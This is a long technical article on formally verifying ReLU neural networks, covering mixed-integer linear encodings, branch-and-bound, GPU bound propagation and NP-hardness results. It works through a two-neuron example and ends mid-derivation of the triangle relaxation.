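# Mixed-integer linear programming and GPU-accelerated branch-and-bound for neural network verification

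## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given set, or finding an input in that set that violates the property. It applies the methods of formal verification, which are used to prove programs and circuits correct, to systems whose behaviour programmers did not explicitly write. Interest rose sharply around 2017, when engineers were considering neural networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance.

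For the most common type of network, the question translates exactly into a mixed-integer linear program, a well-studied kind of optimisation problem with off-the-shelf solvers. Those solvers can handle only networks of modest size. The strongest current verifiers use the same basic search method, branch-and-bound, but do its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks.

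### Networks, input sets and properties

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers without loops. Every unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z, called the pre-activation, through a fixed nonlinear function. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs h = max(0, z), and is called on when z is positive and off otherwise. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, describe ReLU as the most commonly used function of its kind. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided regions with one such function on each, and all the exact methods depend on this structure.

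Verification starts after training, so the weights are constants and only the input varies. The user chooses the set of inputs to verify. For an image classifier, this is usually a box around one image, in which each pixel may change by at most a small amount ε. For a controller, it is a list of ranges for the sensor readings. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart. One of their input sets contained every state in which the cart was within 0.5 of the centre of the track, its speed was at most 0.2, and the pole leaned between 4 and 5 degrees to one side while turning at a rate of at most 0.1.

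A property is a condition on the output. For example, Lomuscio and Maganti required the network's score for pushing the cart right to exceed its score for pushing left by at least 100. Such a condition can be expressed as a single number, the margin m(x), which is positive exactly when the property holds at input x. For the cart, m(x) is the score for right, minus the score for left, minus 100. (Authors differ on whether a margin of exactly zero counts as a pass.) For a classifier, m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Many classifiers end in a softmax layer, which converts scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier can leave it out, as Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess observed in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017).

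A property with several parts also needs only one margin. This is the smallest of the parts' margins if all the parts must hold, and the largest if any one is enough. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan et al., 2017) showed that a few extra layers at the end of the network can compute these minima and maxima. Verifying any property built from linear inequalities with "and" and "or" therefore means checking whether the minimum of m(x) over the input set is positive.

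### Testing, attack and proof

People usually check a neural network by running it on examples. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A box around an image contains infinitely many real-valued points, so no finite sample covers it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about aircraft collision avoidance. Earlier certification work on one such system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many cannot show that a network with continuous inputs has no faulty advisory between the tested points.

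An adversarial attack is a more targeted test. It starts from a point in the input set and changes the input step by step to reduce the margin, typically by following the gradient. A successful attack produces an input that anyone can run through the network to confirm the failure, but an unsuccessful attack does not prove that no such input exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that several published defences withstood the attacks known at the time but were later defeated by new ones.

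A verifier can return a third kind of answer, a proof that no failing input exists. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time; an incomplete verifier may end with "unknown" however long it runs. Researchers readily give up completeness for speed but hardly ever give up soundness, and the scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem instance as a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

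In practice, complete and incomplete verifiers differ less sharply than their definitions suggest. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions unanswered. Its advantage is that it answers more of them when given more time.

### A two-neuron example

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show where the difficulty lies. Let x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1], and let

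- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2,
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2),
- m = 2.5 - h1 - h2.

The property is that h1 + h2 stays below 2.5. (The first layer is the same as in a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*; the margin is different.)

The example is small enough to solve by hand. The two ReLUs can each be on or off, which gives four patterns. In these patterns, h1 + h2 equals 0, x1 + x2, x1 - x2 or 2·x1, and none of these expressions exceeds 2 anywhere in the box. The true minimum of m is therefore 0.5, which occurs all along the edge x1 = 1, and the property holds.

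Checking every pattern is infeasible for a real network, because n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. The alternative that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the layers. Under the rule Cheng and colleagues give, the lower limit of a weighted sum is its value when each input is at whichever end of its range makes its term smallest, and the upper limit uses the opposite ends. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. In the example, z1 and z2 both lie in [-2, 2], so h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 2], and m is at least 2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5.

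That bound is correct, but it does not prove the property. It does not refute it either, because no input produces a margin of -1.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently. h1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, -1), so no input makes both equal 2. A verifier that uses only interval arithmetic would be sound, but it would have to answer "unknown" here.

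The neuron bounds l and u are numbers, such as the -2 and 2 in this calculation, that provably enclose a pre-activation z over the whole input set. If l < 0 < u, as for both units here, the neuron is unstable, meaning that it may be on for some inputs in the set and off for others. A stable neuron is always on or always off, so it behaves as a linear function, and the difficulty of verification comes entirely from the unstable neurons.

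### Linear programs, relaxations and branch-and-bound

A linear program minimises a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations or inequalities. These constraints define a region with flat sides, and if the region is bounded, the minimum lies at one of its corners. The simplex method moves from corner to corner until no neighbour is better, and solvers handle large linear programs efficiently. Verification becomes a linear program if every ReLU in the network is fixed as on or off. With both units on, the example is to minimise 2.5 - 2·x1, where x1 and x2 lie in [-1, 1] and both z1 and z2 are at least 0. The minimum is 0.5. Katz and colleagues proved that leaving the choice between on and off open makes the problem NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm that solves all cases grows extremely fast with the size of the network. A mixed-integer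 linear program represents each choice with a variable that can only be 0 or 1.

A relaxation is an easier problem that allows every true behaviour of the network and some false ones. Because it minimises over a larger set, its minimum is never above the true minimum. A positive result therefore proves the property, but a negative result leaves it undecided. One relaxation of the example replaces each equation h = ReLU(z) with three inequalities, h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 2. These are linear, so a linear-program solver can minimise m over them. The minimum is again -1.5, reached for instance at x1 = x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 2, whereas the true network has h1 = h2 = 0 at that input. Better inequalities exclude more of these false behaviours and give a higher bound, but usually require more computation. Interval arithmetic is also a relaxation, and it needs no solver. Methods that pass intervals or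 linear functions through the layers in this way are called bound propagation.

Branch-and-bound recovers the precision that a relaxation loses. It splits the problem into subproblems, computes a lower bound on the margin in each, closes those whose bound is positive, and splits the rest again. If every subproblem is closed, the property holds. The search also tries concrete inputs along the way, and stops with a counterexample if one has a negative margin.

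In the example, branch-and-bound first splits on the sign of z1. Where z1 ≤ 0, the first unit is off, h1 = 0, and interval arithmetic gives m ≥ 2.5 - 2 = 0.5, which closes this case. Where z1 ≥ 0, the bound is still -1.5, so a second split on the sign of z2 is needed. If z2 ≤ 0, the second unit is off and m ≥ 0.5. If z2 ≥ 0, both units are on, x2 cancels out of the sum, and m = 2.5 - 2·x1, which is at least 0.5. Together, the three cases prove that m ≥ 0.5 for every input in the region. Interval arithmetic alone could not have closed the last case, because separate limits on h1 and h2 would again have given -1.5. The proof worked only because h1 and h2 were expressed as linear functions of the inputs, which allowed x2 to cancel.

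The other option is to split the input box. If we divide the range of x2 into five strips of width 0.4, plain interval arithmetic gives m ≥ 0.1 on each strip without splitting any neurons. This is attractive with two inputs, but an image has hundreds or thousands. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that input splitting fails to scale even to the small colour images of CIFAR-10.

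*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) likewise describes bound propagation as incomplete on its own and branching as the step that makes verification complete. Xu and colleagues found a gap in the argument that the search must end once every unstable neuron has been split and only linear pieces remain. Some combinations of splits contradict each other, so no input satisfies them. If the bounding step cannot detect such an empty subproblem, the search may be left with a case that it can neither close nor split further.

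### From Reluplex to GPU verifiers

According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools before 2017 could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their tool, Reluplex, extended the simplex method to ReLUs. It lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLU equations, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, its heading and both speeds, and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Reluplex proved for all 42 networks tested that an intruder straight ahead never leads to "clear of conflict". Checking that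 the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower took about 110 hours of computation for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. It found counterexamples to a third property in 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which the property had not allowed for.

The first verifiers based on mixed-integer programming appeared in the same year, including those of Cheng and colleagues and of Lomuscio and Maganti. Tjeng and colleagues took the approach furthest. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they proved that changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can cause misclassification on exactly 4.38% of test images, and that the classifier is robust on the rest. They also verified properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. Most of those ReLUs were stable on the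 small input boxes they considered, so the problems were easier than one would expect from the size of the networks.

Bunel and colleagues then showed that these verifiers were all forms of branch-and-bound, although Reluplex and a similar tool called Planet came from research on logical constraint solving and the others from optimisation. The verifiers differed in how they chose the next subproblem, split it, and bounded the pieces, and these parts could be interchanged. Bunel and colleagues recomputed the relaxation in every subproblem and chose each split by a quick estimate of its benefit. Their method settled 98.4% of the ACAS Xu properties within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.26% within two hours each. It spent an average of 1.81 seconds on each subproblem, against 0.30 for Reluplex, but did better overall because it needed far fewer subproblems. This version split the input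 box, which suits a network with five inputs. In a 2019 follow-up, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues split on neurons instead to handle image networks.

Most of the 1.81 seconds was spent on linear programs, which run one after another on a CPU. From 2020, researchers worked to reduce that time. Xu and colleagues replaced most of the linear programs with bound propagation, whose steps resemble an ordinary pass through the network, so a GPU can run them efficiently for many subproblems at once. In their tests, this was around 30 times as fast as basic branch-and-bound with linear programs, and up to 3 times as fast as the best complete verifiers then available. α,β-CROWN, the verifier developed from this work, won the 2026 competition.

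## How are a network and its property written as a mixed-integer linear program?

The weighted sums in a trained ReLU network are linear, so the only part a linear program cannot express is the ReLU function, h = max(0, z). The mixed-integer program encodes each ReLU with a few inequalities and one binary (0 or 1) variable.

### Encoding one ReLU

Take an unstable neuron with bounds l < 0 < u. The big-M encoding introduces a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and imposes these constraints:

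- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z - l(1 - a)
- a ∈ {0, 1}

The name comes from a standard integer programming technique that multiplies a binary variable by a large constant, traditionally written M, so that a constraint restricts the solution for one value of the variable and has no effect for the other. Here the constants are u and -l.

If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this forces h = 0, and h ≥ z then forces z ≤ 0. The fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z - l, which holds because z is never below l. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this forces h = z, and h ≥ 0 then forces z ≥ 0. The third constraint becomes h ≤ u, which holds because z is never above u. In both cases h = max(0, z), so the constraints allow no other value of h.

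For the encoding to be exact, the constraints must also allow every true behaviour of the ReLU. Take any z between l and u, and set h = max(0, z). If z is negative, a = 0 satisfies all the constraints, because 0 ≤ z - l. If z is positive, a = 1 satisfies them, because z ≤ u. If z = 0, either value works. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves the equivalence in both directions and extends it to a whole network. If the program includes these constraints for every ReLU and the linear equations for every layer, its solutions are exactly the network's behaviours.

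The proof requires valid bounds only in its second half. Bounds wider than necessary leave the encoding exact but make it harder to solve. An invalid bound removes real inputs from the program. Suppose the property in the two-neuron example were h1 + h2 < 1.5, which is false because the sum reaches 2. If someone entered an upper bound of 0.5 for both pre-activations, the program would contain only inputs with h1 + h2 ≤ 1, and a solver would report the false property as proven.

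A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because its constraints reduce to h = 0 if u ≤ 0 and to h = z if l ≥ 0. The program therefore has one binary variable for each unstable neuron, and there can be far fewer unstable neurons than ReLUs. In one digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found an average of 121 unstable neurons per image when each pixel could change by at most 0.1.

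### The full program for the two-neuron example

Both pre-activations in the example lie in [-2, 2], so l = -2 and u = 2 for each. The complete program is to minimise 2.5 - h1 - h2 subject to

- -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2,
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ 2·a1, h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 - a1),
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2, h2 ≤ 2·a2, h2 ≤ z2 + 2(1 - a2),
- a1 and a2 ∈ {0, 1}.

Fixing the two binary variables leaves an ordinary linear program. Its minimum is 2.5 when both variables are 0 and 0.5 for each of the other three settings. The minimum of the mixed-integer program is therefore 0.5, which matches the hand calculation.

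### Other layers and activation functions

Many of the other components of an image network are linear after training. Tjeng and colleagues list convolutions, average pooling, the shortcut connections of residual networks, and batch normalisation, which rescales values by constants fixed in training. These add equations but no binaries. ReLUs can also reproduce several other piecewise-linear activation functions. Huchette and colleagues list the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant ε instead of setting them to zero. It equals ε·z + (1 - ε)·max(0, z), so it needs one binary. The hard tanh, which limits z to between -1 and 1, equals max(0, z + 1) - max(0, z - 1) - 1 and needs at most two.

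Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values v1, …, vk, needs a slightly different encoding. Tjeng and colleagues first discard every value whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound of some other value, since it cannot change the result. A value in [0, 2] drops out, for instance, if another lies in [3, 5]. Each remaining value vi gets a binary ai, exactly one of which must equal 1, and the output h satisfies

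- h ≥ vi for every i,
- h ≤ vi + (1 - ai)(Ui - li) for every i,

where li is the lower bound of vi and Ui is the largest upper bound among the other values. If ai = 1, the two constraints force h = vi, and since h is at least as large as every other value, vi must be the maximum. If ai = 0, the right-hand side of the second constraint is at least Ui, which is no lower than the upper bound of whichever value was selected, so the constraint excludes nothing.

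Sigmoid, tanh and softmax have no exact mixed-integer linear encoding. Once every binary variable is fixed, the remaining linear constraints describe a flat-sided region, so a program with finitely many binaries describes finitely many such regions, which cannot match a curve exactly. A softmax in the last layer can often be avoided, because the ratio of two class probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Cheng and colleagues show that one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln(α). For example, "at least twice as probable" becomes a score difference of at least about 0.69, which is a linear condition. With three or more classes, a condition such as "the probability is at least 0.9" involves a sum of exponentials and remains nonlinear.

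Curved functions inside the network require an approximation. For arctangent units, Cheng and colleagues used a quadratic formula with an error below 0.0038 and carried the error through the network as an interval. This gives a safe underestimate of how much perturbation the network tolerates rather than an exact value, and the solver has to handle quadratic constraints. α,β-CROWN instead branches on general nonlinear units directly.

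### Input sets

A box is the simplest input set to encode. If x⁰ is the original image and each pixel may change by at most ε, the constraints are -ε ≤ xi - x⁰i ≤ ε for every pixel i, usually with the valid range 0 ≤ xi ≤ 1. Such a box is called an l∞ ball, after the l∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest component.

The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so an l1 ball allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Absolute values are not linear, but this constraint needs no binary variables. The program adds a variable di for each pixel i, with di ≥ xi - x⁰i and di ≥ x⁰i - xi, and requires the di to sum to at most ε. Each di is then at least the absolute change in its pixel, so the true sum of changes is also at most ε, even if some di are larger than necessary.

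The l2 norm is straight-line distance, so an l2 ball of radius ε around x⁰ contains every input x for which the sum of the squares (xi - x⁰i)² is at most ε². No finite number of linear inequalities can reproduce the ball's curved surface, so the exact program contains a quadratic constraint and needs a solver that accepts one. Replacing the ball with a flat-sided shape that encloses it gives a relaxation.

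More generally, the allowed inputs can form any union of flat-sided sets. Tjeng and colleagues mention blurring-type perturbations, in which a small filter acts on the whole image, as a possible application. Rotation and scaling are harder because, as Cheng and colleagues note, bounds on pixel changes do not generally cover them.

### Properties of a single input

Local robustness, the most common property, requires the network to give every point in a small set around an image the same class as the image. If s_c is the score of the correct class c and s_j that of a rival j, the margin is the smallest of the differences s_c - s_j. A verifier can find the smallest margin over the input set by minimizing each difference in a separate program and taking the smallest result. With ten classes there are nine programs, which differ only in the objective. If all nine minima are positive, the classifier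 is robust on that set. Tjeng and colleagues instead used a single program with the max-pooling encoding for the highest rival score, after using bounds to discard classes that could never have the highest score.

A verifier can also add the negation of the property as a constraint and look for any solution. If there is none, the property holds. The annual competition states its problems in this negated form, which swaps "and" and "or". According to Ladner and colleagues, robustness has to be written there as an "or", because a counterexample is an input for which the network predicts any one of the other classes.

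The safety rules for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show both forms. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, and the input set is a box in its five inputs. One rule requires s_0, the score of "clear of conflict", to stay below a threshold T when the intruder is distant and much slower. Its margin is T - s_0, and checking it takes one minimisation. Another rule forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. It holds if at least one of the other four advisories has a score s_j lower than s_0, so its margin is the largest of the four differences s_0 - s_j. This "or" needs no extra binary variables, because the program can minimise a new variable t subject to t ≥ s_0 - s_j for each of the four, and at the minimum t equals the largest difference. In the negated form, a counterexample is an input that satisfies all four inequalities s_0 ≤ s_j.

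An "or" in the description of the counterexample requires either separate programs or additional binary variables. Cheng and colleagues used binary variables to check whether at least k rivals can match or overtake the correct class. Each rival j gets a binary c_j and the constraint s_j ≥ s_c - M(1 - c_j), where s_j is the rival's score, s_c is the correct class's score, and M is at least as large as any possible lead of the correct class over that rival. Setting c_j = 1 forces rival j to score at least as high as the correct class, and the constraint has no effect when c_j = 0. A second constraint requires the c_j to sum to at least k, so that at least k rivals meet this condition. With k = 1, this describes an ordinary misclassification or tie; Cheng and colleagues used k = 2 in their experiments.

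The size of the perturbation can also be the objective. The smallest adversarial distortion of an image is the distance to the nearest input that the network misclassifies. For the l∞ norm, the program minimises a variable r subject to r ≥ xi - x⁰i and r ≥ x⁰i - xi for every pixel, and requires some other class to score at least as high as the correct one. For the l1 norm, it minimises the sum of the di, while the l2 norm gives a quadratic objective. In the two-neuron example with the origin as the starting point, h1 + h2 can reach 2·r within a distance r, so the margin first falls to zero at r = 1.25. That point lies outside the original box, so the neuron bounds would have to be recomputed for a larger one. This is a drawback of the formulation, since bounds for a large input set leave more neurons unstable. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can avoid it by finding the smallest distortion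 with a binary search that verifies one fixed value of ε at a time.

### Properties that compare several inputs

Some properties compare a network's outputs on two inputs. For example, a credit-scoring network might have to be monotone in income, so that a higher income with all else equal never lowers the score. To check this, the program contains two copies of the network with the same weights but separate variables. One copy receives x and the other x′, with x′i ≥ xi for income and x′j = xj for every other feature. The objective is to minimise f(x′) - f(x), where f is the network's output, and the property holds if the minimum is at least zero.

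This test confirms that the output h1 + h2 of the two-neuron example never falls as x1 rises, because x1 enters both units with a positive weight. For x2 the minimum is -1, which occurs when x2 rises from -1 to 0 while x1 stays at 0 and the output falls from 1 to 0. The program for this test has four binaries because each copy of the network needs its own two. Doubling the number of binaries squares the number of on/off patterns.

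Global robustness also takes two copies of the network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as globally robust in one output if any two inputs from a region that differ by at most ε in each component produce outputs that differ by at most δ. Its example is adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not lead to very different commands. Both inputs range over the entire region, whereas local robustness fixes one of them. The condition on the inputs is symmetric, so maximising f(x′) - f(x) once is enough to bound the absolute difference.

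Two separate copies do not fully use the fact that the inputs are close together. Fukuda and colleagues therefore also bound the difference between each neuron's values in the two copies, and let branch-and-bound split on the sign of that difference. On 817 problems, this was faster and solved more than splitting on individual neurons, but it is incomplete because fixing the sign of a difference does not make either ReLU linear.

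Cheng and colleagues had already solved a two-copy problem in 2017. Their "maximum resilience" is the smallest perturbation, measured in the l1 norm, that can push a class out of the top k, taken over all inputs that the network assigns to that class with sufficient confidence. The unperturbed input is also a variable, so the result describes the whole network rather than its behaviour near one image.

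Until recently, users could not state such properties directly in VNN-LIB, the field's common file format, which describes the property and refers to a separate file for the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version assumed one network with a single input and a single output. Users who needed two copies had to merge them into one larger network, so verifiers could not share bounds between the copies, and the file being verified was no longer the one in use. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. A query can now declare several networks and mark one as equal to another, for monotonicity or global robustness, or as having the same structure with different weights, for comparing a network before and after retraining or quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Queries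 can also constrain values inside a network.

VNN-LIB 2.0 was adopted quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version in this format, although tools fell back on the old format when they did not support a construct.

### What the early MILP verifiers achieved

The first verifiers of this kind passed the program to a commercial solver. Lomuscio and Maganti used Gurobi and considered only ReLU networks, and Cheng and colleagues used CPLEX. In 2017, Cheng and colleagues tested a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 50 units on five images at two perturbation sizes each, with 12 threads and a one-hour limit. When they set M to 10,000 for every unit, CPLEX solved three of the ten problems. When they computed smaller constants and prioritized branching in the early layers, it solved eight. Computing maximum resilience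 required more computation, taking 2,247 seconds with 360-fold parallelism for a simulated driving controller with 60 inputs and 70 hidden units.

Both groups used one symmetric constant per neuron, with -M ≤ z ≤ M. According to Tjeng and colleagues, only one of four earlier MILP verifiers, a 2018 verifier by Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo, used separate lower and upper bounds. Tjeng and colleagues' own verifier also used separate bounds, and a presolve step tightened them before the main solve. When they used the symmetric constant instead, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing the bounds.

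Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier found the smallest l∞ distortion on small digit classifiers 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from an earlier publication instead of running both programs on the same machine, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. They also compared their exact distortions with lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers, and the best bound was less than half the true value. If a network tolerated changes of up to 0.1, those verifiers could have certified it only up to about 0.05.

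Their main experiments measured adversarial error, the share of test images for which some permitted change leads to a wrong class. A counterexample for an image raises the lower bound on this share, and a proof of robustness lowers the upper bound. Certified accuracy is 100% minus the upper bound. The table gives some of the results, with a time limit of 1,200 seconds per image on eight CPU cores. "Certified" training minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss, while "adversarial" training uses examples found by an attack.

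| Images | Training | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | ε | Error found by attack | Proven limits on error | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% (exact) | 3.5 s |
| MNIST | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 46 s |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 136 s |
| MNIST | Certified | 500 | 298 | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 312 s |
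| MNIST | Certified | 4,804 | 173 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% (exact) | 5.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | 6,244 | 371 | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 15 s |

At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, a strong gradient attack found errors on 39.22% of the images, almost ten percentage points below the true share of images with errors. The results depend much more on how a network was trained than on its size. The two classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1 have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took almost 40 times as long per image and left three percentage points undecided. The network with only 500 ReLUs was the hardest to verify, and the MILP solver ran out of time on 372 images for which an incomplete verifier found proofs.

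The largest network was mostly stable. It also misclassified 72.93% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images, so its certified accuracy was only 22.4%.

The results also depended on the solver. On the first network in the table, Gurobi took 3.5 seconds per image, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 19 and 36 seconds and left some images undecided. Exact programs of this type are still used, and Ladner and colleagues list a mixed-integer formulation, with neuron bounds from GPU bound propagation, among the methods that α,β-CROWN applies to smaller networks.

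## Why do these programs become hard to solve as networks grow?

A mixed-integer program for a ReLU network can be hard to solve for three reasons. No known algorithm is fast on every network. The linear relaxation that a solver uses to close subproblems is loose and tends to become looser in deeper layers. The search may also have to solve a very large number of linear programs, each containing the whole network.

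### Worst-case hardness

Katz and colleagues published a proof with Reluplex that verification is NP-complete. The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula has v variables, each true or false, and c clauses. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "p or not q or r". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, that uses a compact version of this translation. Each of its networks has v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs.

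One way to build a network of this size starts with one ReLU per clause. For "p or not q or r", the unit computes ReLU(1 - p - (1 - q) - r), which simplifies to ReLU(q - p - r). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these c units, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

The clause units are not enough, because the inputs can also be fractions. If every input is 1/2, each clause unit receives 1 - 3/2 = -1/2 and outputs 0, whatever the formula. Each input x therefore gets two more ReLUs, which combine as

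t = 1/2 - ReLU(x - 1/2) - ReLU(1/2 - x).

This is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The second output, y2, is the sum of these distances, so it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 is a satisfying assignment. The property that no such input exists holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Translating a 3-SAT formula into a verification problem takes little computation, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. Nobody has found an algorithm that does this, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The benchmark contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. It is mainly meant to catch bugs in verifiers, since each formula comes with the correct verdict.

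NP-completeness also requires that every "yes" answer, here the existence of a counterexample, has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange objected that a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and that the proof put no limit on the number of digits needed to write them down. They used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. Given the pattern, a single linear program determines whether any input produces it and violates the property.

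The proof also shows that the hardness comes from the ReLUs, not the continuous inputs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, a verifier can check every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in time polynomial in the size of the rest of the problem.

Sälzer and Lange found a second flaw, in the translation from 3-SAT, though the theorem was never in serious doubt. The original proof contained a small subnetwork meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it accepted every input between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced the subnetwork with a version of the formula for t above, and Katz and colleagues made a similar repair in an extended version of their paper.

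Sälzer and Lange proved that verification remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and under very weak conditions on the weights. One output is enough in the SAT ReLU network because y1 is never above 1 and y2 is never below 0, so the difference y1 - y2 reaches 1 exactly at a satisfying assignment. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the proof to networks that use only ReLU activations.

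Approximating the answer is also hard in the worst case. If the nearest adversarial input is at distance r₀ and a verifier certifies a smaller radius r, the ratio r₀/r measures how much robustness the verifier misses. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) proves that for the l1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 0.99·ln(n) on every network with n neurons, unless P = NP. Because ln(n) has no upper limit, the theorem also rules out guaranteeing any constant ratio. The proof translates set cover, another classic problem, into a network. Under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm, the paper also shows that any algorithm with the 0.99·ln(n) guarantee needs time at least exponential in some fixed power of n.

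All these theorems concern the hardest networks of each size. The proofs choose the weights so that the network encodes a logic or covering problem, and there is little reason to expect training on images or flight data to produce such weights. NP-completeness would still hold if a verifier settled almost every trained network in seconds. Weng and colleagues' own experiments illustrate the difference. On small trained networks, their fast method certified radii within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact values from Reluplex, and it was more than 10,000 times as fast. (These tests used the l∞ norm, so they do not bear directly on the l1 theorem.)

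Sälzer and Lange point out that practical networks easily meet the conditions for their hardness proof, so restricting the architecture is unlikely to make verification easy in general. The proof does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the size of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified a triumph given the hardness result. Explaining why the solver handles some trained networks in seconds and fails on others requires looking at how it works.

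### The triangle relaxation

A mixed-integer solver begins by letting each binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. To see what this does to one ReLU, take the two big-M constraints that contain a, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z - l(1 - a), and solve each for a:

- a ≥ h/u
- a ≤ 1 - (h - z)/(-l)

A suitable a exists only if the lower limit is no greater than the upper one. Multiplying both limits by the positive number -l·u and collecting the terms in h gives

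h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

If this inequality holds and z lies between l and u, some a between 0 and 1 satisfies both constraints, so a can be dropped from the program. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, the inequality describes a triangle in the (z, h) plane with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU follows the two lower edges. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this the Planet relaxation, after the early verifier, and notes that many verifiers use it.

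In the two-neuron example, l = -2 and u = 2, so the upper edge is h ≤ (z + 2)/2 for each unit. Adding the two edges gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

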